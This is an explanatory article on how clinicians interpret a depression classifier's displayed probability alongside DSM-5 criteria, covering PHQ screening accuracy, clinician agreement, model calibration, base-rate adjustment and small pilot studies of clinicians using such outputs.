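# How clinicians weigh an AI depression classifier's probability against DSM-5 criteria

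## What does a clinician check to diagnose depression?

An AI depression classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort people into depressed and not depressed. Its input may be recorded speech, writing or questionnaire answers. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, called the model probability, which some systems show to the clinician making the diagnosis. For example, a psychologist or doctor who has interviewed a patient and has the official criteria for depression in mind might see "probability of depression 0.65" on a screen.

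To diagnose depression, a clinician works through a set of rules about the person's symptoms, how long they have lasted, what harm they do and what else could explain them, because no blood test or scan can settle the question. How the developers trained and tested the model, and how common depression is among the people who come to that clinic, affect how to read the 0.65 but aren't part of the diagnosis.

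### The criteria

The rules come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013. A text revision, DSM-5-TR, followed in 2022 and left the depression criteria as they were, according to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a reprint for clinicians. Criterion A is a list of nine symptoms. The patient must have had at least five of them during the same two weeks, as a change from how they were before, and at least one of the five must be the first or second on the list:

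1. depressed mood for most of the day (in children and adolescents, irritable mood counts too)
2. much less interest or pleasure in almost all activities
3. a clear change in weight without dieting, for example more than 5% in a month, or a change in appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowing that other people can see
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness, or guilt that is excessive or out of place
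8. trouble thinking, concentrating or making decisions
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide, a specific suicide plan, or an attempt

These symptoms must be present nearly every day, except for weight change and the ninth symptom. Criterion B adds that the symptoms must cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of life. The remaining three criteria are exclusions. Criterion C rules out episodes caused by a drug, a medicine or another illness. Criterion D rules out episodes better explained by a psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. Criterion E requires that the patient has never had a manic or hypomanic episode (a period of abnormally high mood and energy), not counting any brought on by a substance or another illness.

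In this invented example, the patient is a 54-year-old bus driver whose mother died seven weeks ago. His daughter made the appointment. He says he isn't sad, only worn out. For the past month he has woken at four nearly every morning, eaten little and felt exhausted all day, and he reads the same newspaper paragraph three times. He has given up fishing and no longer rings his friends. He thinks he should have visited his mother more. He drinks three beers an evening, up from one, and has missed four days of work.

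The patient's problems with appetite, sleep, energy and concentration count as four symptoms, and loss of interest would be the fifth. Whether he has lost interest depends on why he stopped fishing. If he is too tired to carry the gear but would still enjoy it, he has only four symptoms and doesn't meet criterion A, which requires at least five, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The clinician can also count what other people observe, so if his daughter says he looks miserable all day and is often in tears, depressed mood can count even though he denies it. His guilt about his mother could be a further symptom or ordinary regret, depending on whether the clinician finds it excessive.

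The other criteria also require judgment. The clinician has to decide whether four missed days count as significant impairment, and whether the drinking started before or after the bad sleep. An underactive thyroid can cause similar symptoms. SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US government's mental health agency, lists it as an example of a medical cause to rule out. If the driver recalls two weeks at age thirty when he barely slept, felt wonderful and spent his savings, the diagnosis may be bipolar disorder instead of major depressive disorder.

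Then there is the death. The previous edition, DSM-IV, had a separate exclusion for bereavement: as SAMHSA summarises it, symptoms after a loss counted only if they lasted longer than two months or came with certain signs of severity, such as marked impairment or suicidal thoughts. DSM-5 dropped that rule. In its place is a note telling clinicians to consider whether the patient has a depressive episode on top of a normal response to the loss, in light of the person's history and the norms of their culture. So the driver, in week seven, might have failed the old rule and could meet the new one with exactly the same symptoms. (Whether the criteria define depression or only indicate it is a dispute of its own.)

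The American Psychiatric Association's *Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR* (2022), in its chapter on how to use the manual, describes the criteria as guidelines and rejects using them in a "rigid cookbook fashion". A clinician may diagnose someone who falls just short of the full criteria if the symptoms are persistent and severe. The chapter also warns against applying the criteria too loosely, because diagnoses would then no longer give clinicians a common language. It notes that impairment is inherently difficult to judge and recommends asking relatives as well as the patient. A clinician who expects to get missing information later, perhaps from a relative, can record doubt by marking the diagnosis "provisional", which is about as close as the manual comes to a probability.

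### Two questionnaires that look like the criteria

Many clinicians also give the patient a questionnaire. The best known is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9). Each item covers one of the nine symptoms, and the patient rates how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total can range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more usually counts as positive. The driver might give himself 3 for sleep, 3 for fatigue, 2 each for appetite, concentration and interest, and 1 for guilt, for a total of 13.

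The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its last item, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm. Researchers increasingly prefer it because most people who tick that item turn out not to be suicidal, as Wu, Levis and colleagues (2020) note in *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9*. Their analysis of 16,742 people found a correlation of 0.996 between the two scores, and a cut-off of 10 worked best for both, so the two are interchangeable for most purposes. AI developers often use a PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 cut-off as the training label, the answer that a classifier learns to predict.

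A PHQ score is a sum of symptom ratings, so someone can reach the cut-off without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis, even though the items closely match the DSM-5 symptoms. For example, someone who marks 3 for sleep, 3 for fatigue, 2 for appetite, 2 for concentration and 0 for both mood and interest reaches the cut-off but fails criterion A. The total also doesn't account for alcohol, thyroid disease, psychosis or past mania.

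Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies that had given participants both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. They excluded psychiatric patients and people already known to have depressive symptoms, because screening is meant to find unrecognized cases. Compared with semi-structured interviews, in which a trained clinician follows set questions but can probe further, a cutoff score of 10 or more correctly identified 85% of people with major depression (the sensitivity) and 85% of those without it (the specificity).

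That accuracy is good for a one-page form, but only about 10% of the people in the data had major depression. Among 1,000 such people, the PHQ-9 would flag 85 of the 100 who are depressed and 135 of the 900 who aren't, so fewer than four in ten positive results would be correct. Negeri and colleagues therefore describe screening as a two-step procedure, in which a clinician assesses everyone who scores above the cut-off.

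The PHQ-9 also misses some people who have major depression. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) reports scores from the same 100 studies, across all types of interview. People with major depression averaged 13 and people without it averaged 4, but about a quarter of those with the disorder scored 9 or less.

Changing the scoring doesn't remove the mismatch. A German survey of 4,483 adults, *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, used the questionnaire's alternative scoring method, which counts symptoms roughly as the DSM does instead of adding up points. Only 54.5% of the people this method classed as depressed were depressed according to a standardised diagnostic interview, and it detected 37.9% of those the interview identified.

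### How often two clinicians agree

Those comparisons treat the interview's diagnosis as correct, and a researcher's structured interview is more uniform than an ordinary consultation. Before DSM-5 came out, the American Psychiatric Association tested how consistently clinicians made its diagnoses under ordinary conditions. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) report the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. At eleven academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. Each interviewed in their usual way and then filled in a computer checklist of the criteria.

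The measure of agreement was kappa. Raw agreement flatters clinicians, because two people who handed out diagnoses at random would still agree quite often. Kappa subtracts that:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For major depressive disorder in adults, the pooled kappa over four sites was 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.35. Kappa at individual sites ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. On the field trials' scale, values from 0.20 to 0.39 are "questionable". Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia.

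Suppose two clinicians assess the same 100 patients and each diagnoses major depressive disorder in 30, a rate within the range at the four sites. By chance alone they would agree on 58 patients. With a kappa of 0.28, they agree on about 70. Both diagnose depression in 15 patients, and neither does in 55. In the other 30, only one clinician diagnoses depression. A second clinician therefore confirms the first one's diagnosis of depression about half the time.

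This was a poor result for one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and new wording can't explain it, because the criteria had not changed from DSM-IV. An editorial on the trials, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, called it "obviously a problem". Regier and colleagues attributed much of it to patients who have several disorders at once. If one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress while the other decides that post-traumatic stress accounts for all the symptoms, they disagree on depression. Earlier field trials had often excluded such patients. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, added in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can fluctuate over several weeks, so the patient may have somewhat different symptoms at the second interview.

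Both explanations are plausible and describe ordinary practice. Structured interviews seem to produce better agreement. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment*, a study of Iranian adolescents, cites earlier work that found a kappa of 0.69 for depressive disorders with the standard structured interview for DSM-5, though figures from different samples are hard to compare directly.

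Some of the disagreement may also reflect what individual clinicians think matters. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI-written replies to mental health messages. Their agreement was poor despite shared instructions, and interviews traced it to different clinical outlooks, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Rating a chatbot's reply is different from diagnosing a patient, but the finding suggests that more careful reading of the rules would not remove every disagreement. When a classifier's output conflicts with a clinician's diagnosis, another clinician might also have disagreed with that diagnosis, so it isn't a fixed standard for judging the output.

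### What clinicians do in practice

The best recent evidence on everyday assessment is *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a survey of 585 clinicians that Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues published in August 2026. Most respondents worked in the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden or the Netherlands. Most were psychologists or nurses, and only 22 were psychiatrists. The researchers recruited online through social media, mailing lists and a paid survey platform, so the sample probably leans towards people comfortable with technology.

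Among the clinicians, 83% used rating scales, and the same share used unstructured interviews, where the clinician asks whatever seems useful. Fewer used semi-structured interviews (65%), and 40% used fully structured ones, where every question is fixed in advance. Most clinicians mixed methods. They said they needed between 3 minutes and 15 hours to identify depression in a typical patient, with a median of one hour.

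In the same survey, about 80% of clinicians combined the interview, scales and history by clinical judgement, weighing them in light of experience. Only 11% used a statistical method, meaning a formula or model (even a simple cut-off score) that fixes how much each piece of information counts. Navandi and colleagues regard this as a gap between research and practice, since studies across many fields have found statistical prediction modestly more accurate than expert judgement. They also acknowledge that validated, easy-to-use models for depression are scarce, which makes clinicians' reliance on judgement more understandable.

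Seeing a probability doesn't by itself move anyone from the 80% to the 11%. A statistical model produced the 0.65, but the clinician who weighs it against the driver's tiredness, his daughter's account and his beer is still combining the evidence by judgement.

When asked whether they would like AI decision support, 43% of clinicians said probably or definitely, 33% said probably not or definitely not, and 24% didn't know enough to say. Before answering, each clinician read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of the AI. One gave no information about its accuracy, one told them to assume high accuracy, and one presented actual data. Interest did not differ significantly between the three groups. This comparison covers only 359 people because of a fault in the survey tool, and reading a short description is a poor substitute for seeing a system assess patients correctly or incorrectly.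 Still, the result is some evidence that quoting an accuracy figure is not enough to make clinicians want these systems.

### Trust, reliance and decision confidence

Clinicians' interest in having a tool is a weak guide to what they will do with its output, so it helps to distinguish trust, reliance and decision confidence. Trust is the clinician's attitude that they can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the clinician's behaviour, whether they follow the output, adjust towards it or ignore it. Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is ignoring a right one. Decision confidence is how sure the clinician says they are of their own decision. It has no fixed connection to the model probability, so a clinician can be nearly certain that the driver is depressed while the screen shows 0.65.

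A clinician's trust in the classifier can easily differ from their reliance on it. A clinician who thinks highly of the system may still set aside its probability of 0.65, and it is good practice to do so when the driver has just described a sleepless fortnight he had at thirty and the recording the model analysed contained no trace of it. Another clinician may doubt the whole technology but, with ten minutes left and a full waiting room, use the number to settle a close decision.

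If a clinician has already decided that a patient has depression, a high probability from the classifier may make them more confident without changing the diagnosis, including when they and the model have made the same mistake. In the survey by Navandi and colleagues, 77% of clinicians described themselves as confident, very confident or extremely confident in identifying depression, but the survey did not measure whether they were right.

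These differences also limit what an experiment can detect. When the classifier's output matches what the clinician already thought, the final decision looks the same whether or not the clinician relied on it. Researchers can therefore detect reliance mainly when the clinician and the classifier disagree, and most clearly when the clinician's opinion is recorded before and after seeing the output. Over-reliance is even harder to establish because researchers must also know that the output was wrong, and for depression they usually check this against a questionnaire score or another clinician's diagnosis.

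## What does a displayed probability say about the patient?

To produce a probability such as 0.65, the software turns the input into features, combines the features into a score, and converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which it often compares with a threshold. Developers make choices at every step, and some of those choices change the probability for the same patient.

### From recording to number

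The speech classifier in Feng's *A Pilot Study on Clinician-AI Collaboration in Diagnosing Depression from Speech* (2024) uses only sound. It cuts the recording into quarter-second windows and turns each into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the voice has at each frequency. Depressed speakers tend to use a narrower range of vowels, so one neural network is trained to tell vowels apart. It reduces each utterance to a list of numbers, called features. Another network produces a probability for each block of 21 utterances, and the average of these is the probability for the whole interview.

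Inside such a network, the last thing before the probability is usually a score, s, which can be any positive or negative number. The logistic function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The formula converts a score of 0 to 0.50, 0.62 to 0.65 and 3 to 0.95. It converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, so it is no evidence that 65% of the people who get 0.65 are depressed.

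Many developers therefore add a correction, which they fit using data from people the model was not trained on. *Before the Clinic* (2025), a paper on design principles for healthcare AI, lists three common methods. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.62 becomes 0.31, and the screen shows 0.58 instead of 0.65. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. All three change the numbers without moving a lower-scoring patient above a higher-scoring one.

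Systems with several kinds of input also have to combine them. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) describes one that calculates separate probabilities from the sound of the voice, the words and the timing of the conversation, then averages them using the weights that worked best on a set of development interviews. Those weights were 0, 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The sound of the voice therefore had no effect on the final probability, and a clinician would be mistaken to think this system had detected something in the bus driver's tone.

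A cut-off turns the probability into a yes or no, and 0.5 can be a poor choice. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-120b read 275 interview transcripts and return a depression probability for each. It ranked people well. A randomly chosen depressed participant received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-depressed one about 82% of the time (this measure is the AUC, and chance would be 50%). Yet the cut-off that best separated the two groups was about 0.15. That doesn't prove the probabilities were too low, because the best cut-off also depends on how developers weigh missed cases against false alarms. But 0.30 counts as a yes at that cut-off, so a clinician who read it as "probably not depressed" would be contradicting the model's classification.

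### Probability of what?

A classifier estimates the probability of whatever its training labels record, which is often a PHQ score at or above the cut-off. The most widely used speech dataset, DAIC-WOZ, contains interviews of 189 adults by a human-controlled animated character. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview, and 57 (30%) scored 10 or more.

A model trained on those labels estimates how likely it is that someone with this voice, or these words, scored at least 10 on the PHQ-8. A clinician could get the actual score in a few minutes by giving the patient the questionnaire. Because the labels are PHQ-8 scores and not diagnoses, *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* calls the task screening. Other papers are less precise. For example, in *Confidence Estimation for Automatic Detection of Depression and Alzheimer's Disease*, Wu, Zhang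 and Woodland (2024) describe the positive cases in the same dataset as "diagnosed as depressed".

The difference can be large. In the pooled PHQ-9 data from the previous section, about 39% of people at or above the cut-off had major depression, and so did about 2% of those below it. Suppose 0.65 is exactly the right probability that the driver would score 10 or more, in a setting like that one. Suppose also that the recording carries no information about the diagnosis beyond what it reveals about the score. His probability of major depression is then

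0.65 × 0.39 + 0.35 × 0.02 ≈ 0.26

The second assumption is rough, and the drop would be smaller in a psychiatric clinic, where more of the people above the cut-off are ill. Still, a well-made model can accurately predict a patient's questionnaire result even when the probability of the diagnosis is below 50%.

A few datasets do have clinical labels. In ANDROIDS, a collection of 116 Italian interviews, clinicians following the DSM-5 decided who counted as depressed.

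Researchers can also skip the labels and ask a language model about the diagnosis directly. In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online talk to a system built on GPT-4. The system began with open questions, formed a hypothesis and went through the relevant DSM-5 criteria one at a time. It then estimated the likelihood that the person met the criteria for each of nine disorders, and the researchers counted an estimate of 50% or more as meeting them.

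This is the event a clinician cares about, but naming it in the instructions doesn't make the answer a correct probability. Sikström and colleagues report no test of whether the people given 65% had the disorder 65% of the time. They compared the yes-or-no answers with the diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them. For depression, they report a kappa of 0.54, slightly above the 0.50 for the PHQ-9. They also report a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 45%, but with 193 of the 303 participants reporting a depression diagnosis, those figures would give a kappa of about 0.19. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the depression result is hard to use.

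### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the condition. According to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), about seven in ten patients who get 0.70 should turn out to have it. A model that fails this test is misleading however well it ranks patients. For example, a model that gives every depressed patient 0.52 and everyone else 0.51 has a perfect AUC, but its numbers are useless as probabilities. A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing between patients. In a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, a model that gives everybody 0.30 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the clinician identify which patients are depressed.

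The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort patients into bins by model probability, measure the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share who were really positive, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed share in bin b − mean probability in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b and n is the total. An invented example with 100 patients:

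| Model probability | Patients | Mean probability | Depressed | Observed share | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.09, which is an average across bins with different errors. The error is zero for the 40 patients in the lowest bin. But among patients with probabilities around 0.65, including the driver, only 45% were depressed.

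Real models show the same problem. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated setting for psychologists working with AI, used isotonic regression on a model that predicts a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The expected calibration error fell from 0.128 to 0.028, but the largest gap in any single bin was still 0.162. Both figures also depend on where researchers draw the bins and how many people fall in each. If ten people were given a probability of about 0.65 and seven of them were depressed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%.

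### Uncertainty about the probability

The 0.65 indicates uncertainty about whether the driver is depressed. How much to trust that figure is a separate question, because the model may have been trained on data from hundreds of people like him or from almost none.

Wu, Zhang and Woodland built a model that estimates both the probability of depression and the uncertainty around it. The network produces two positive numbers, a for depressed and b for not depressed. The probability is a / (a + b), and the uncertainty shrinks as a + b grows. A screen that shows only the probability leaves this uncertainty out. With a = 13 and b = 7, the probability is 0.65 and the standard deviation around it is about 0.10. With a = 1.3 and b = 0.7, the probability is still 0.65, but the standard deviation is about 0.28, so values from 0.4 to 0.9 are quite plausible.

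A display could add a range, or a violin plot, whose width shows how likely each value is. *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction* (2025) calculates ranges for depression scores and uses data from a separate set of people to set their width. These ranges are also model outputs, so they need their own testing. A narrow range gives little reassurance if the patient differs from everyone in the data.

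A high probability can be wrong even when the range around it is narrow. With perfect calibration, one in ten patients given 0.90 is not depressed. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) had psychiatrists review errors their model had made at high probability.

### The same 0.65 in three clinics

Calibration holds for a particular group of people. If a model is calibrated in a clinic where 30% of patients are depressed, its probability of 0.65 already takes that base rate into account. For a clinic with a different base rate, the probability has to be recalculated with the new rate in place of the old one.

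This is easiest with odds, the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. Where 30% are depressed, the odds before anyone looks at the model are 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. A probability of 0.65 means odds of 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86. The model's output has therefore multiplied the odds by 1.86 / 0.43, which is about 4.3. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio: the output is 4.3 times as common among depressed people as among the others. Applying it to different base rates gives:

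| Share depressed in the clinic | Odds before | Odds after (× 4.33) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.86 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.33 | 0.81 |

When the same software analyses the same recording, the patient's probability of depression should be about one in three in a general practice where 10% of patients are depressed, and about four in five in a specialist clinic where half are. If the screen shows 0.65 in both places, the figure is too high for the general practice and too low for the clinic.

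The calculation assumes that the proportion of depressed people can differ between settings, but that the distribution of model scores within the depressed and non-depressed groups stays the same. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, depressed patients in a specialist clinic tend to be more severely ill, and the non-depressed patients there may have anxiety or post-traumatic stress, which resemble depression more than good health does.

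Even the PHQ-9, which has fixed questions, performs differently from place to place. In the pooled studies, a score of 10 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* tested it on 676 patients receiving care for chronic conditions such as HIV and hypertension in South African clinics. The same cut-off identified only 42% of those with major depression but rarely flagged anyone else, so its likelihood ratio was 11.9. About 11.5% of these patients were depressed, so a positive result meant a 61% chance of depression, compared with the 42% chance calculated from the pooled likelihood ratio.

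Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, found a similar mismatch in a US health survey. If the questionnaire wrongly flagged 15% of people without depression, as in the pooled studies, at least 15% of respondents should have scored 10 or more even if none of them was depressed. Only 788 of 8,301 (9.5%) did. A classifier that analyzes voices or free conversation can vary in more ways than a questionnaire, so the 0.33 and 0.81 in the table are better than an unadjusted 0.65 but are still approximations.

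The training data can also have an artificial base rate. Depressed people are the minority in most datasets, so developers often multiply the depressed examples until the groups are closer in size, as Feng did, and as Wu, Zhang and Woodland did. If a model trains on equal numbers of each group and nobody corrects for this, an output of 0.65 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. Where 30% of patients are depressed, that gives a probability of 0.44.

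### Can clinicians take the number at face value?

Some recent calibration results look excellent. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.04 for a DAIC-WOZ model that combines sound, words and summary measures of speech. *R-GCRED*, a system that retrieves supporting evidence and then recalibrates its estimate, reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.038, against 0.121 for a language model working from a prompt alone. Wu, Zhang and Woodland (2024) found an ECE of 0.312 for a standard network on DAIC-WOZ, and 0.217 after correction. Their figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because they scored the probability of whichever answer the model chose, but recalibration is clearly worth doing.

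A small average error doesn't show that the probability is accurate for an individual patient, though. Weber and colleagues tested their model on 47 interviews, too few to check calibration in each part of the scale. The model identified all the depressed men in the test set but only 14% of the depressed women, so a low probability didn't reliably rule out depression in a woman, however well calibrated the model was overall.

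Performance on new people is the better test, but researchers seldom run it. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review article, notes that in one survey of brain-imaging models, external validation was rare and none of the studies had assessed calibration. *Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* did test its model on a new group of 1,468 students, of whom 10.1% were positive for depression risk. The AUC was 0.81, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.090. Assigning every student a probability of 10.1% would have scored 0.091. The model could rank students by risk, but its probabilities were hardly more accurate than the base rate. The paper accordingly claims only that the model can rank students.

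*Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife* studied a related task, forecasting who will develop depression for the first time. It found that most of its models overestimated the risk at predicted probabilities of 0.5 and above, the range where a clinician would start to take notice.

#### Numbers from language models

Language models raise a further difficulty because someone has to choose the model and word the request. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rater estimated PHQ-8 scores for the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

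Two models can rank people about equally well and still flag very different numbers of them. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had typical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but Mistral's scores ran much higher. Out of 100 people, 30 of whom had screened positive on the questionnaire, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the positives, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. Even reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

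When Lin reset each model's threshold using 40 local participants with known PHQ-8 scores, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two models disagreed about a participant fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to fix because the models rank people differently, and changing a threshold can't change a ranking. Lin tested only models of up to 21 billion parameters, without letting them reason first, and acknowledges that frontier models may differ. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, and they might not have done much better, given how often clinicians disagree about depression.

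A model's calibration can improve even when it receives no new information about the people it assesses. In *Prompts Without Evidence*, Vu and Balloccu (2026) gave small models the written records of 701 patients with major depression and 1,071 healthy controls, then added a passage to the prompt that mentioned brain scans without supplying any. In the two models they analysed most closely, the probability of depression rose for patients and controls alike. One model's expected calibration error fell from 0.376 to 0.164, probably because it had been classifying almost everyone as healthy and now did so less often.

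*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models overestimate how likely they are to be right, most of all on hard tasks. The study did not test depression diagnosis, but there is little reason to expect diagnosing it from a transcript to be easy.

#### What the models respond to

A probability could be well calibrated on one set of interviews because the model picks up on how those interviews were run. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages from the same participants that contained either a lot of talk about symptoms or very little. A text model's depression probability was on average 0.42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages, while an audio model's hardly changed. The text model's difference is partly appropriate, since clinicians also listen for symptoms. But a text model could give the driver very different probabilities depending on whether he spent fifteen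 minutes talking about his sleep or his bus route.

The interviewer's questions can also affect the result. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained some models only on the participants' words and others only on the interviewers' questions. On the Italian interviews, one type of model scored 0.98 when trained on the questions and 0.79 when trained on the participants' words, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the English datasets, models relied on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" and their follow-ups. But on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, the same type of model scored lower when trained on the questions (0.53) than on the participants' words (0.68).

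In a clinic, a psychologist who suspects depression will ask more about it. If the software's input includes those questions, the 0.65 may partly reflect the psychologist's own suspicion. A psychologist who then combines the probability with their impression of the interview could count that suspicion twice.

Models that depend on such features tend to fail on other datasets. Ishikawa and Duke rebuilt a published model for Chinese interviews that had an AUC of 0.98 on its original data. Its AUC was 0.67 on a different Chinese dataset and 0.42 to 0.56 on another, depending on the severity cutoff for depression. Both of these samples were small (36 and 62 people), but the drop is far too large to be due to chance alone.

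#### A comparison with psychiatrists' diagnoses

In *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) avoided the questionnaire-label problem by comparing their tool with psychiatrists. The tool films a person's head for about a minute, measures tiny involuntary movements and outputs a depression probability, which it corrects by temperature scaling. The participants were 98 outpatients at a hospital in Shenzhen, three-quarters of them aged 12 to 18. Two psychiatrists interviewed each participant using DSM-5 criteria, and the researchers converted the psychiatrists' conclusions into a severity rating from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as high risk. Adjustment disorder could also be rated 3, so even this label is broader than major depressive disorder.

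The tool flagged 95.9% of the high-risk patients, compared with 83.6% for a self-report depression scale, and the paper presents it as a sensitive first filter. Its specificity was 4.0%, and it flagged 94 of the 98 patients. Of those 94, 70 were high risk (74.5%), the same proportion as among all 98 patients, of whom 73 were high risk.

At the threshold Zhu and colleagues used, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 1.0, so it would have given a clinician no reason to think depression any more likely than before. The tool flagged 96% of everyone, and flagging that many people at random would be expected to catch 11 or 12 of the 12 high-risk patients whom the self-report scale missed. The tool caught 11, a result that Zhu and colleagues stress, and they suggest that it detects people who can't or won't describe their feelings. The underlying probabilities may still contain some information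 that a higher threshold would bring out. However, the researchers report that they evaluated calibration but give no values, so readers can't tell how likely depression is in a patient who scores 0.65.

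## What happened when clinicians were shown a depression probability?

Few researchers have shown a depression probability to people with clinical training and recorded their reactions. Two studies come close to the bus driver's case, with fifteen participants between them. In one, ten students, six of them in clinical psychology, judged recorded interviews with a speech classifier's help. In the other, five Danish psychologists tried out a model that estimates from questionnaire answers which treatment a patient needs. Participants in both studies said they would treat the number as one piece of evidence, but most of those who discussed diagnosis said they would not base one on the number alone. Neither study counted how often participants actually changed a decision.

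### Four interviews and a speech classifier

Feng and Theodora Chaspari sent mass emails at a university to recruit graduate students in clinical psychology or a related field. All ten participants were women aged 21 to 35, and nine were doctoral students. Those outside clinical psychology studied public health, educational psychology or cognitive neuroscience. Feng calls them clinicians, but "trainees" is more accurate. The clinicians in the survey by Navandi and colleagues had an average of nine years' experience assessing or treating depression.

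Each participant listened to four recordings from DAIC-WOZ, the collection of interviews led by an animated character. The four speakers had PHQ-8 scores of 3, 7, 12 and 16, two below the usual cut-off of 10 and two above it. Participants couldn't ask the speakers anything, so if the character had not asked how long a symptom had lasted, or about past mania, they had no way to find out.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three screens:

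| Group | People | What the screen offered |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 3 | The recording and its subtitles |
| Probability | 3 | The same, plus the model probability |
| Explanation | 4 | The same, plus the model probability and explanations of it |

The explanation group saw a plot of how much each utterance contributed to the output. They also saw the spectrogram, which shows the voice's energy at each frequency, with the most influential areas highlighted in white.

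Participants saw a probability for the whole interview and a local one that changed as the recording played, rather than a single figure like the driver's 0.65. One participant complained that the local probability changed too slowly for her to tell which part of the conversation it referred to.

The classifier is the vowel-based model described in the previous section, from Feng and Chaspari's *A Knowledge-Driven Vowel-Based Approach of Depression Classification from Speech Using Data Augmentation* (2022). It had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a macro-F1 of 0.65 on the DAIC-WOZ development set.

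F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really are positive:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the depressed speakers and one for finding the others. Suppose 30 of every 100 speakers are depressed, about the share in DAIC-WOZ as a whole. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the classifier finds 24 of the 30. If its macro-F1 is 0.65, it must also wrongly flag about 28 of the other 70, so fewer than half of the people it flags would be depressed.

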